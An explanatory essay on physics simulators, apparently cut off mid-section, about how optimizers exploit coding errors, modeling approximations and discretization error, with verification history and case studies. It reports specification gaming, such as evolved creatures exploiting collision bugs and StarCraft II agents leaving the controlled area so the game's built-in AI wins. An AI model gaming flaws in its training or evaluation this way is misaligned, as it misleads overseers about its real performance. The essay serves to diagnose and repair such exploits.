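# Coding errors and modeling approximations as sources of simulator exploits

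## What a simulator is and where its errors enter

A physics simulator is a program that uses a mathematical model to compute, step by step, how a physical system moves. Engineers use simulators to test designs before building them. Robotics researchers use them for training, since a simulated robot can fall a million times without damage. Training uses an optimizer, which is any procedure that searches for the behavior or design with the highest score. Examples include reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, and evolutionary search, which mutates candidates and keeps the best. Training usually produces a policy, which is the rule, often a trained neural network, that chooses the robot's actions.

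Every simulator differs in some way from the system it represents. Optimizers sometimes find exploits, which are behaviors that score well only because of such a difference. For example, a simulated robot might gain speed without any source of energy, or pass through a wall it should have climbed. The cause can be a coding error, where the program does not compute what its specification (a precise written statement of what the code must compute) requires. It can also be a modeling approximation, a simplification of the physics that the developers chose and the program implements correctly. The distinction seems to matter a good deal for removing exploits, because a programmer can quickly correct a reversed sign, but a simplification that works as intended can only be replaced with another that has its own faults.

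### From the real system to the running program

The word "simulator" covers several layers of software. *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, by Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues, separates the physics engine, which computes motion and contact, from the simulation framework, which wraps an engine and adds robots, sensors and tasks. It describes engines as implementations of mathematical models and lists both mathematical approximations and implementation choices among the factors that affect an engine's accuracy. Errors can enter through either layer, at any of four links between the real robot and the score a researcher sees.

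Someone has to begin by writing equations for the real system. In MuJoCo's *Computation*, the documentation chapter on the mathematics of a physics engine popular in robot learning, they take the form

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $v$ is the velocity of the joints, $M$ their inertia, and $c$ the Coriolis, centrifugal and gravitational forces. The term $\tau$ collects the forces from motors, springs and outside pushes. The forces at contacts and other constraints are $f$, and $J^{T}$ converts them into forces on the joints. This equation already simplifies the physics. Friction is especially awkward because, with perfectly hard contacts, the standard Coulomb law is not well defined in continuous time (Painlevé's paradox), so engine developers have to choose a substitute. Errors at this link are modeling approximations and wrong numbers, such as a friction coefficient that nobody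 measured.

A computer advances the equations in discrete time steps of length $h$, often a few thousandths of a second. The discretization error is the difference between the exact solution and the stepped one. Solvers that repeatedly refine an approximate solution add further numerical error when they stop early, as they often do in practice.

Then a programmer turns the stepped equations into source code. Coding errors enter at this stage, for example a wrong sign, a wrong index or a forgotten case.

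Finally, the source code becomes a running program, with a particular compiler, numerical precision, settings file and memory contents. Errors can enter at this stage even if the engine's source code is correct. According to mjlab's *Changelog*, until version 1.3.0 (April 2026) the built-in actuators of mjlab, a robot-learning framework on top of MuJoCo, silently replaced a joint's friction and added motor inertia with zero whenever the user left those two fields blank. MuJoCo could then solve its equations correctly, but for a robot with the wrong joint properties.

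### One pass through the loop

The simplest main loop in MuJoCo's *Simulation* is two lines of C that call the step function until simulated time reaches ten seconds. The simulation work happens inside that call, which runs through 25 stages. Genesis World's *Theory and Modeling* describes its engine's rigid-body step as three layers: forward dynamics, collision detection and a constraint solve. The order varies a little between engines, but the parts are much the same.

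The program has to find the pairs of bodies that may touch. A scene with $n$ shapes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 60 shapes make 1,770, and checking every pair in detail would take too long. The engine therefore uses quick tests on bounding boxes and spheres to make a short list of candidates. It also leaves some pairs out on purpose. By default, MuJoCo ignores contact between a body and the parent body it is attached to, because the two would otherwise touch permanently at the joint. A pair may therefore be missing by design or by mistake, and the list alone is not enough to tell which.

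For each candidate pair, a geometric routine computes whether the two shapes touch, where, and how deeply they overlap. MuJoCo simplifies this step by replacing an irregular mesh with its convex hull, the shape of a rubber sheet stretched around it, so a simulated mug has no inside unless the modeler builds it from several convex pieces.

Next come the forces. The program adds up gravity, motors, springs and dampers, and works out how the bodies would accelerate if nothing touched. The contact solver, the part that computes the forces between touching bodies, then finds the pushes that keep them from sinking into one another and corrects the accelerations. With those in hand the program advances the state. A standard scheme, semi-implicit Euler, updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

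$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

The loop repeats until the robot falls or time runs out, which ends the attempt, called an "episode". A reset then returns the state to a starting configuration, and the next episode begins.

### Three coding errors

Damping, a force that opposes motion like the drag in a door closer, takes very little code. The sample controller in MuJoCo's documentation multiplies every joint velocity by −0.1 and copies the result into the motor commands. If the minus sign is missing, the force pushes in the direction of motion. For a joint with one unit of inertia, one unit of force per unit of command and no other forces acting on it, the correct code leaves 37% of the starting speed after ten seconds, while the wrong code multiplies the speed by 2.7. Reversing the sign changes the power of a damping force with coefficient $b$ from $-bv^2$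 to $+bv^2$, so the error adds energy at a rate proportional to the square of the speed. In an arm that moves slowly toward a target, the erroneous force is tiny and the arm's controller corrects for it. But when an optimizer is rewarded for running or throwing, the error favors moving the joints as fast as possible, because faster joints gain energy faster.

Developers do make mistakes of this kind. MuJoCo's *Changelog* lists a March 2024 fix in MJX, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, to a function that had applied incorrect damping when the inertia matrix was in dense form. Another fix, from December 2023, concerns actuators that push relative to a moving reference point, as on a four-legged robot, and could break conservation of momentum.

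An equally small coding error can drop a collision pair from the candidate list. MuJoCo gives each shape two integer masks, contype and conaffinity, and lets a pair through if the first shape's contype shares a bit with the second's conaffinity, or the other way round. If a programmer types "and" for "or", the mistake has no effect under the default masks, because both halves of the condition hold. But when a user sets the masks so that only one half holds, the two shapes pass through each other without any force. If they are a foot and the floor, the robot drops out of the scene and somebody notices. If they are a forearm and the edge of a table, nobody may notice until an optimizer finds that the shortest path to the object runs through the tabletop. A missing pair within the robot's own body would let it fold a leg into its torso to fit under an obstacle.

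MuJoCo's developers have fixed errors like this. In June 2024 they fixed missed collisions that arose under a setting common for robots imported from the URDF file format. A month earlier they fixed an MJX fault that could skip capsules, the round-ended cylinders that often serve as limbs. In December 2023 they fixed a fault, released six days earlier, in which two boxes produced no contact if one sat deep inside the other. A policy might reach that state by slamming one box into the other hard enough with a long enough time step, even though a careful modeler would never start the boxes that way.

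A reset can cause errors if it doesn't restore every variable that affects the simulation's future, and some of these are easy to forget. Positions and velocities are obvious, but MuJoCo's contact solver also starts each calculation from the accelerations of the previous step, which is called warm starting. MuJoCo's developers acknowledge that this in effect adds another state variable. The starting guess changes the answer only if the solver stops before converging, and the effect is usually very small. MuJoCo's own reset function handles the standard variables, but users and frameworks often write the state directly. In April 2026, the mjlab developers replaced a function that zeroed the motors' targets but didn't clear their delay buffers, so a robot could carry out old commands after the program had moved it to a new pose.

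If a reset leaves old velocities in place, a robot begins the next sprint already running. How much an optimizer gains from this depends on the scoring. If each episode is scored separately, the policy gains nothing by ending an episode at speed, though it can still learn to use the speed it starts with. If the score covers several episodes in a row, ending each one in a headlong dive raises the score directly. Leftover solver values are much less useful to an optimizer. Their main harm is probably to reproducibility, because contact amplifies tiny differences into quite different trajectories.

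MuJoCo also has an intentional feature that could be exploited. It automatically resets the simulation when a value becomes invalid or too large, so a policy about to lose points for a fall could in principle drive values out of range and return to its starting pose. Users have been able to turn off the automatic reset since August 2024.

### Two modeling approximations

The next two departures survive any amount of proofreading, because the code matches its specification.

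A simulator can model the floor as a stiff spring. The program lets the foot sink in a little and pushes back with a force $kd + b\dot{d}$, where $d$ is the depth, $k$ the stiffness and $b$ the damping. A 10-kilogram robot on a spring of 100,000 newtons per meter rests about a millimeter below the surface. MuJoCo's developers consider a bare spring prone to instability. MuJoCo instead uses a spring and damper to set a target acceleration, and its contact solver then finds forces that approach the target as closely as a user-set parameter allows. The developers chose soft contact because perfectly hard contact with friction leads to problems that are NP-hard (no known method solves all of them quickly), and because real materials deform. They regard both hard and soft contact as approximations to physical reality, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

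The optimizer can exploit the spring. If that 10-kilogram robot stamps a centimeter deep, the floor stores 5 joules, enough to lift the robot 5 centimeters. The damping determines how much of that energy comes back, and a value chosen for numerical stability need not match real ground. A hopping policy can tune its rhythm to the simulated floor's bounce and then fail on concrete. A subtler side effect in MuJoCo's model is that a contact can start to slip only with some motion perpendicular to the surface. MuJoCo's developers call such effects small but undesirable if one assumes hard contact, and argue that they add realism for soft contact.

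In MuJoCo, the force of a basic actuator is a constant times the command, plus optional terms for the actuator's length and velocity. If the optional terms are zero and no limits are set, the motor delivers any force within the same time step, at any speed. In a real motor, the current takes time to build, the available torque falls as the shaft spins faster, and the windings heat up. A policy trained with the idealized motor can reverse full torque at every step, or 500 times a second with 2-millisecond steps, and can balance or shuffle along on a vibration that no gearbox would transmit. It can also apply full force to a joint that is already moving fast, which would take more power than any battery could supply. To narrow this gap, MuJoCo's developers added arbitrary actuator delays in February 2026 and, in April, a model of a direct-current motor with optional electrical dynamics, heating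 effects and a more detailed friction law. The modeler still has to select these options and find the right values for them.

### Where discretization error belongs

Discretization error falls between coding errors and modeling approximations. Simulator authors accept it deliberately, as they accept a springy floor, because halving the time step doubles the computation. Unlike the error from a springy floor, it shrinks predictably as the time step gets smaller.

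A motor force that lags its command, closing the gap to the commanded value with time constant $T$, shows how error depends on step size. Over a time of $T/10$, the exact solution closes 9.52% of the gap. One explicit Euler step of that length closes 10%, two half-length steps close 9.75%, and four quarter-length steps close 9.63%. The errors are 0.48, 0.23 and 0.11 percentage points, so each halving of the step roughly halves the error. On smooth motion, a fourth-order method such as Runge-Kutta divides the error by about sixteen with each halving. With a step of $3T$, explicit Euler overshoots so far that the gap flips sign and doubles at every step. MuJoCo has both Euler and exact versions of this lag.

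Rerunning the same policy with a smaller time step is therefore a rough way to tell these errors apart. If the policy's advantage disappears, it came from the discretization. A smaller step doesn't fix coding errors or modeling approximations, so damping with a reversed sign still adds energy and the springy floor still gives by a millimeter. The comparison needs averages over many runs, because small numerical differences grow quickly in scenes with contact and individual trajectories soon diverge.

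The choice of integration scheme matters as well as the time step. MuJoCo's developers report a complicated pendulum that diverges quickly under two of their integrators, conserves energy well under Runge-Kutta, and loses energy under a fourth. The energy gain in the diverging cases is an artifact, meaning unphysical simulated behavior, whether or not an optimizer exploits it, and an optimizer rewarded for height or speed very likely would. In May 2026 the developers restricted a roughly month-old scheme for spinning bodies because it added energy in the presence of contacts and fluids. In July they replaced it with one under which spinning bodies no longer gain energy and tumbling ones lose a little. They listed the May change under general changes rather than bug fixes, which seems fair because the formula worked as intended. But it was used in conditions where it should not have been,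 which shows how thin the boundary between coding errors and modeling approximations can be.

### Why an optimizer changes the stakes

A simulator error does no harm if no simulation reaches it. People who use a simulator by hand stay within a narrow range of sensible states, with feet on the floor and joints moving at moderate speeds, and they tend to fix what looks wrong there. Optimizers visit far more states. In November 2023 MuJoCo's developers reported about a million steps per second for their standard humanoid on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, which is a billion steps in about 17 minutes. Suppose a fault appears in one state out of a million. Someone who watches ten seconds of simulation at 2 milliseconds per step sees 5,000 states and will almost certainly miss it. A billion steps of random exploration would reach it about a thousand times, and once reaching it raises the score,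 the optimizer adjusts the policy to return to it.

Deliberate testing finds errors even in simple scenes. *PHYFU* (2023) automatically generated test inputs for physics engines and found the most errors, over a thousand, in scenes containing only balls and walls on the engines Brax and Taichi.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising machine behavior, distinguishes systems that game their training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment and do things the developers thought impossible. Most simulator exploits are of the second kind. A wall constrains a simulated robot only as far as the collision code and the contact model enforce it. The optimizer uses only states and scores, which don't show whether added energy came from a reversed sign in the code, a springy floor or an overlong time step.

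## The view that verification removes coding errors and leaves model error

The people who maintain a simulator can tell a coding error, such as a reversed sign, from a modeling approximation, such as a springy floor, but an optimizer cannot. Engineers who compute air flow, heat and stress faced the same two kinds of error long before anyone trained robots in simulation, and they settled on two checks. Verification comes first and checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation then checks whether those equations describe the real system well enough. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, described these checks as "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations", wording he took from the software engineer Barry Boehm and from Frederick Blottner, who had written about verifying a flow code.

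Roache considered verification and validation as distinct as mathematics and physics. If he is right, a programmer can remove every exploit that rests on a coding error without testing on a real robot. Model error, the difference between the exact behavior of the mathematical model and the behavior of the real system, would remain, because careful programming cannot reduce it. Babuška and Oden (2006) made a similar distinction in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, arguing that engineers can carry out verification with a high degree of confidence and that validating mathematical models is the major bottleneck.

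### A ball, a wrong sign and a soft floor

Suppose a 1-kilogram ball lands on a springy floor like the one described earlier, with a stiffness $k$ of 10,000 newtons per meter and a damping $c$ of 40 newton-seconds per meter. At depth $x$ the floor pushes back with a force $kx + c\dot{x}$. Gravity matters little during the brief contact. Without it, the ball obeys

$$m\ddot{x} + c\dot{x} + kx = 0$$

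and a ball that arrives at speed $v$ follows

$$x(t) = \frac{v}{\omega}\, e^{-ct/2m}\sin\omega t, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{k}{m} - \frac{c^2}{4m^2}} \approx 98 \text{ per second.}$$

The ball is back at floor level when $\omega t = \pi$, after about 32 milliseconds. By then the exponential has cut its speed to 0.53 of the impact speed. Bounce height goes with the square of the speed, so a drop from 0.10 meters gives a bounce of 0.028 meters, and the next bounce is under a centimeter. (A simulator that forbids the floor to pull on a departing ball ends the contact slightly earlier and gets 0.57.)

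Reversing the sign of the damping also reverses the sign of the exponent, so the ball leaves the floor at 1.90 times its impact speed. The same 0.10-meter drop now leads to bounces of 0.36, 1.30 and 4.69 meters. An optimizer rewarded for height would need no clever control, since the robot only has to keep landing.

A programmer who finds the error can fix it by changing one character. The corrected damper only removes energy, so the fix closes this exploit for every policy, including policies nobody has thought of. Modeling approximations can rarely be repaired so easily and completely, which is the strongest point in favor of the engineers' view.

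The corrected floor is still soft. A body pressing on it with 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram robot, sinks 50 millimeters, which is the force divided by the floor's stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter. A robot can use those 50 millimeters to pass under a bar that should have stopped it. Proofreading the code won't reveal this problem, because it comes from a modeling approximation.

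### Acknowledged and unacknowledged errors

Engineers had terms for this difference by the late 1990s. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998) defines verification as checking that a program faithfully carries out the model its developers had in mind and solves that model accurately. It defines validation as finding out how closely the model matches the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". *Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Lee, Ghia and colleagues, 2016) describes the guide as the first engineering standards document on the subject.

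The committee also separated error from uncertainty. Uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how roughness is distributed over a turbine blade. An error is a deficiency that somebody could recognize on inspection, and the committee divided errors into acknowledged and unacknowledged ones. Developers know about and accept acknowledged errors, such as round-off in the computer's arithmetic and physical approximations that simplify a model. Unacknowledged errors are mistakes, such as programming errors.

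In these terms, the reversed sign is an unacknowledged error and the soft floor is an acknowledged one. If nobody measured the damping of the real floor, the value of 40 is an uncertainty. The categories don't quite match the split between coding errors and modeling approximations, because discretization error is also an acknowledged error, like the soft floor.

Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) explained in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* why acknowledged and unacknowledged errors need different treatment. Developers know where an acknowledged error comes from, so they can in principle measure it, and they may leave it in place if it is small enough or impractical to remove. They have no straightforward way to estimate or bound the size of an unacknowledged error. They can warn users in a manual about 50 millimeters of sinking into the floor under 500 newtons, but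 they can't list a reversed sign that nobody has noticed. This seems a good reason to look for coding errors first. However, "acknowledged" means only that the developers know about the error, and a user who has never read the manual may be just as surprised by the soft floor.

Later standards have kept the two-part structure. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, divides verification into code verification, which checks that the program is correct, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular calculation. It then uses that estimate when comparing the calculation with experiments. *V&V Methodology Comparisons* (Peters, Tschaepe and colleagues, 2011) compares ASME's 2009 standard for fluid dynamics with the AIAA guide and three documents from fire safety and nuclear engineering. The 2016 edition of NASA's modeling standard had separate headings for verification,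 validation and uncertainty characterization. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) replaced that edition, and NASA (2026) issued a handbook for applying it.

Software engineers use the same words differently, which causes trouble when the two groups work together. Oberkampf and Trucano pointed out that the IEEE defines validation as testing a program for compliance with its requirements. A physics engine could pass that kind of validation without anyone comparing it with a real robot.

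### Three terms in a policy's score

Oberkampf and Trucano wrote the difference between nature and a computed result as a sum of four terms: measurement error, model error and two numerical terms, the last of which combines finite step size with programming mistakes. For simulator exploits it is more useful to set measurement error aside and give programming mistakes a term of their own. Let $J(\pi)$ be the score of a policy $\pi$. Then

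$$J_{\text{code}} - J_{\text{real}} = (J_{\text{code}} - J_{\text{disc}}) + (J_{\text{disc}} - J_{\text{model}}) + (J_{\text{model}} - J_{\text{real}})$$

Here $J_{\text{code}}$ is the score the program outputs, $J_{\text{disc}}$ is the score the discretized equations would give if a flawless program solved them, $J_{\text{model}}$ is the score under the exact solution of the model, and $J_{\text{real}}$ is the score on the real system. The equation holds for any simulator because $J_{\text{disc}}$ and $J_{\text{model}}$ cancel. It is useful for showing which activity addresses which term.

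In this example, the score is the height of a ball's first bounce after a 0.10-meter drop. The program uses the semi-implicit Euler scheme with 2-millisecond steps, starts with the ball just touching the floor, and gives the damping the wrong sign. For illustration, a real ball on the real floor is assumed to keep 60% of its speed and so bounce to 0.036 meters.

| Term | Size in the example | What works on it |
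|---|---|---|
| Code minus discretized equations | +0.368 m | Code verification, followed by a correction |
| Discretized equations minus model | −0.002 m | Solution verification, followed by smaller steps |
| Model minus real system | −0.008 m | Validation measures it; a better model or better parameter values reduce it |

The faulty program reports 0.394 meters, more than the 0.36 from the exact calculation, because the coarse steps add to the error caused by the wrong damping. The formula's first term includes all of this combined error. Correcting the sign sets the first term to zero and leaves the other two unchanged, so the simulator reports 0.026 meters, a centimeter too low.

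An optimizer can gain little from a bounce that is too low. But each term depends on the policy, and the third term is positive for a robot that walks under the bar.

Reducing one error term can also enlarge another. A developer could cut the sinking from 50 millimeters to half a millimeter by making the floor a hundred times stiffer and the damping ten times stronger, which keeps the rebound factor at 0.53. But the semi-implicit scheme is unstable on that floor at 2-millisecond steps, so the better model requires shorter steps and more computing.

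The order of the checks matters because the error terms can cancel. Oberkampf and Trucano warned that perfect agreement with an experiment doesn't show that any single term is zero. Suppose an engineer leaves the reversed sign in the code and lets a fitting routine choose the damping that best matches real bounces of 0.53. If the routine may choose negative numbers, it will settle on −40. The two wrong signs cancel, so every comparison with the real ball looks excellent, but once somebody corrects the code, the negative damping makes the floor add energy. For this sort of reason, Roache held that engineers should finish verifying a code before they compare it with any experimental data.

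Roache was equally firm that the code was not to blame for the third term. If a user applies a program for incompressible flow to a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20, the results will be badly wrong, but he considered this a modeling problem rather than a code problem. In his terms, engineers who show that a simplified model agrees with a fuller one have "justified" the simplification but not validated it, because both models may differ from reality in the same way. The same caution applies to a robotics team that checks a fast simulator against a slower, more detailed one.

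### Whether verification is ever finished

The view requires coding error to reach zero, and its supporters disagree about whether anyone can establish that it has. Roache thought that developers can and should complete code verification. He argued that if the numerical error shrinks at the theoretically expected rate as the steps get smaller, only strange coding could make the result misleading. He considered reading the source code neither necessary nor sufficient for verification.

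Oberkampf and Trucano compared verification to building a legal case, in which evidence accumulates but never becomes proof. In the opposing position, as they describe it, verification can be finished, but it covers only the options tested and must start again after any change to the code. *Verification and Validation*, an introduction from the international engineering simulation association NAFEMS, more optimistically describes benchmark tests as proving that the software implements its equations correctly.

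For a simulator that an optimizer will search, the legal case is probably the better comparison. Tests in which two boxes merely touched would have missed the MuJoCo fault in which the boxes made no contact when one was deep inside the other. Roache mentioned a similar possible exception, a limit on a parameter that the convergence test never reached, but he considered such exceptions unusual. An optimizer visits millions of unusual states and returns to those that raise its score.

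A machine-checked proof could in principle settle the first term for all inputs its assumptions cover, but it would leave the third unchanged. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. A theorem prover can settle only the first question. In their example, a short program contains a proof that a particle's kinetic energy is never negative, given a positive mass. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the definition of a particle, which leaves out charge and spin, fits any particular use. One could likewise prove that the corrected floor returns exactly $kx + c\dot{x}$, and the 50 millimeters would then follow as a theorem.

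### The objection that nobody can validate a model of nature

Some critics reject the terms "verification" and "validation". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that verifying or validating a numerical model of a natural system is impossible. They were concerned with models that governments use to justify public decisions, such as whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste.

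Their argument starts from the meaning of "verify", which is to establish as true. This is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated premises can affect the outcome. Suppose a person says she will stay home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false. Models of nature are always incomplete in this way, because their input parameters come from partial data, they average over fine detail, and the measurements used to test them rest on assumptions.

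Agreement with data is limited evidence that a model is true. Inferring a model's truth from a correct prediction is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. If someone stays home whenever it rains, finding her at home doesn't show that it is raining, since she may have stayed home to work despite good weather. More than one model can also fit the same data, and errors in two assumptions can offset each other unnoticed.

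The ball's rebound factor depends only on the ratio $c/(2\sqrt{km})$, so a floor with a stiffness of 40,000 and a damping of 80 gives the same 0.53 as the original floor, from every height. Drop tests that record only bounce height cannot distinguish the two floors, however many are run. Under 500 newtons, though, the original floor compresses by 50 millimeters and the stiffer one by 12.5.

Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can only confirm a model, always partially and by degrees, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further study. They granted that a model's closed mathematical components may be verifiable, as an algorithm within a program may be. This gives the first term of the decomposition most, but not all, of the support it requires. They also noted that a match with a known exact solution covers only the range of that solution, and engineers build simulators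 to go beyond it.

Roache replied scornfully that the three critics had no intuitive concept "of error tolerance, or of range of applicability, or of common sense". His objection is a serious one, because validation in engineering means showing that a model is accurate enough, over a stated range, for a stated purpose, and has never meant establishing truth. A floor that sinks by a millimeter may be good enough for testing a walking gait. The AIAA committee had included this standard in its definition with the phrase about intended uses, and had added that no fixed level of accuracy suits all simulations.

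The two sides agree on more of the logic than their tone suggests. Oberkampf and Trucano agreed that nobody can prove a model of physics correct, only disprove it, and that engineers validate individual results rather than whole codes. The engineers' practical answer to the two floors is to press on the floor as well as drop a ball on it. Oreskes and colleagues would welcome the extra test, since they hold that varied observations make a model more probable, but they would deny that any number of tests could prove the model correct. Some of the dispute is about words, and it spread beyond geology and aerospace. Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists called validation essential in some papers and impossible in others.

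The substantive disagreement is over who decides whether a model is good enough. Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated the argument that a model need only be adequate for its purpose. Analysts of nuclear waste sites had proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate. They also worried that modelers who can't meet a performance criterion will relax it until they can.

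In robot training, the difficulty comes more from the range of conditions the simulator must cover than from motive. A bridge engineer can list the loads a bridge will carry and validate a model for those. A person who trains a policy states a purpose, such as walking quickly, but the optimizer determines which forces, speeds and postures the simulator has to get right. The AIAA committee used "prediction" only for applying a model under conditions for which it has not been validated, and cautioned that verification and validation do not directly establish its accuracy there. A policy that has found a new way of moving is usually operating under such conditions.

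The engineers' reply therefore works best when somebody enforces the range. If a project can tolerate 10 millimeters of sinking, the example floor is good enough for forces up to 100 newtons. An optimizer can exceed that limit unless the developers build it into the training, for instance by ending any episode in which the contact force goes above 100 newtons.

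## The view that exploits are mistakes to find and fix

Many simulator builders train on a simulator before anyone has verified its code, then repair whatever looks impossible in the results. They treat an exploit as a bug report, because correcting the fault that the optimizer found gives the next user a better simulator. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) made this case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, after collecting firsthand stories from researchers who use evolutionary search. They grouped some of the stories under the heading "unintended debugging" and argued that exploits reveal faults that would otherwise stay in the code as liabilities.

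There are good reasons for this view. An exploit comes with a policy that developers can replay to reproduce the fault and keep as a test after the repair, whereas an ordinary bug report may describe a fault that nobody can reproduce. The search for a policy also concentrates on faults that matter for the task, because errors that don't affect the score can't influence the search. Developers don't need to know in advance which errors to look for, and once an exploit exposes an unacknowledged one, they can measure and remove it.

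### Sims's creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. A small network in each creature set the torques at its joints, and the search changed body and network together. He selected for swimming, walking and jumping, but got several results he had not wanted.

For the swimmers, Sims first advanced the simulation with the simple Euler method. According to Lehman and colleagues, this worked well at ordinary speeds, but some creatures evolved a quick twitch in small body parts, and the accumulated error drove them through the water unrealistically fast. A weight bouncing on a spring shows why quick motion matters. If $\omega$ measures how fast it swings and $h$ is the time step, each explicit Euler step multiplies its energy by a constant:

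$$E_{t+h} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_t$$

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a slowly oscillating weight ($\omega$ = 5 per second) gains 2.5% in energy over 0.1 seconds. A weight that oscillates ten times faster reaches about nine times its initial energy in the same time.

"Discretization error" is a better name for this than "bug", the term Lehman and colleagues use, because a program can implement Euler's method correctly and still add energy. The simulator Sims described in print that year used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method that estimates its error and shortens the step when necessary, which was probably the fix.

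The jumpers exploited a plain coding error. If a creature knocked corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents a video with "bloopers" of this general sort, outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

The walkers were scored on average ground speed over ten seconds, and some evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, sometimes with a somersault to keep going. The simulator was not at fault, since real towers fall too. Sims changed the test so that each creature settled to a stable height, without friction or muscle force, before scoring began. When he later had pairs of creatures compete for a cube, he let them settle again and started taller ones farther away, because falling onto the cube would have been an easy way to win.

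### Soft robots, a landing aircraft and a wall

Sims removed Euler's method from his program, but the same kind of error appeared in other people's programs. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time with a rule of thumb that gave bodies with fewer cells a longer time step. Lehman and colleagues recount that bodies shrank to a few cells, which made the time step so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected contact. The force that pushed them back out added energy that had no physical source, and the creatures vibrated along the floor.

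Suppose the 1-kilogram ball used earlier hits the floor at 2 meters per second. The floor's stiffness is still 10,000 newtons per meter, but this time there is no damping. With 20-millisecond steps, the ball can travel 40 millimeters into the floor before any force acts. The floor then pushes with 400 newtons for the whole next step, which changes the ball's velocity by 8 meters per second, so it leaves at 6 meters per second. With 1-millisecond steps, it leaves at almost exactly 2.

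Cheney's group increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the time-step calculation. Only the time-step adjustment addresses the cause. The size limit stops creatures from shedding cells, and the damping removes some of the energy after the error has created it.

Robert Feldt's 1997 case is a clearer example of a coding error. He was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. He expected a long search but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulation. The evolved programs braked so violently that the value for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over, sometimes to zero, just as adding one to a 16-bit counter at its maximum of 65,535 gives zero. Zero force counted as no stress on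 the pilot, cable or aircraft, so these programs got perfect scores. Feldt went on to propose evolutionary search as a deliberate way to test software, and Lehman and colleagues credit that work as an early contribution to what is now called search-based software engineering.

In the video game NERO, players train robots by evolution, and some robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. A University of Freiburg team's program found a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert. After a certain sequence of moves, the game stopped advancing to the next level and kept awarding points, which raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of the bug, even after decades of play.

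An optimizer can also expose an error without gaining from it. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm when the search suddenly took five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers still reached their targets by whipping the elbow around so that inertia turned the whole robot. This behavior led the researchers to the bug, but it was not an exploit, because the bug made the score harder to get.

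### The StarCraft II agents

The fault in the StarCraft II case was in the training software, not in the physics or the game. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge sets up small battles in which a separate learned policy controls each unit. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that scores rose in the first experiments without intermediate rewards, so his team assumed that training was going as planned. When they watched the games, they saw units running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over the units and won the battles.

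Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, who built the challenge, changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI no longer took over. They could have subtracted points for leaving the area instead, but agents could still have left and accepted the penalty. Dharna and colleagues don't report whether the agents found another way out. They do mention a scoring exploit in the same environment. Agents earned points for damage, so they let enemy units regenerate their shields and then damaged them again. It is unclear which exploit came first, because Dharna and colleagues place the escape after the shield exploit was fixed, while Foerster places it in the first experiments without shaped rewards.

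| Case | Kind of fault | Repair | Sign that it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Discretization error | Probably a better integration method | Later swimmers paddled or wound through the water |
| Sims's jumpers | Coding error | A patch to the collision code | Later creatures moved within the laws of physics |
| Soft robots | Discretization error, by way of the time-step rule | More damping, larger bodies, adjusted time step | Other creatures in the system crawled like inchworms |
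| Aircraft brake | Coding error | Not described | None given |
| NERO robots | Coding error in the game engine | A patch by the game's developers | Robots walked around walls afterwards |
| Q\*bert | Coding error in the game | None described | None |
| StarCraft II | Gap between training software and game | New boundary logic | None given |

These cases give the view fairly good but limited support. Lehman and colleagues report sensible behavior after the repairs to Sims's simulator and to NERO. But the evidence in the last column is thin, because none of these accounts includes a deliberate search for the same fault after the patch.

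### Corrections to a standard benchmark

Benchmarks are better documented than anecdotes, because people need to know which version produced a result. Gymnasium's MuJoCo environments are simulated robot tasks that researchers use to compare reinforcement-learning algorithms. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, they date from 2016, version 1 soon corrected several configuration errors, and hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them.

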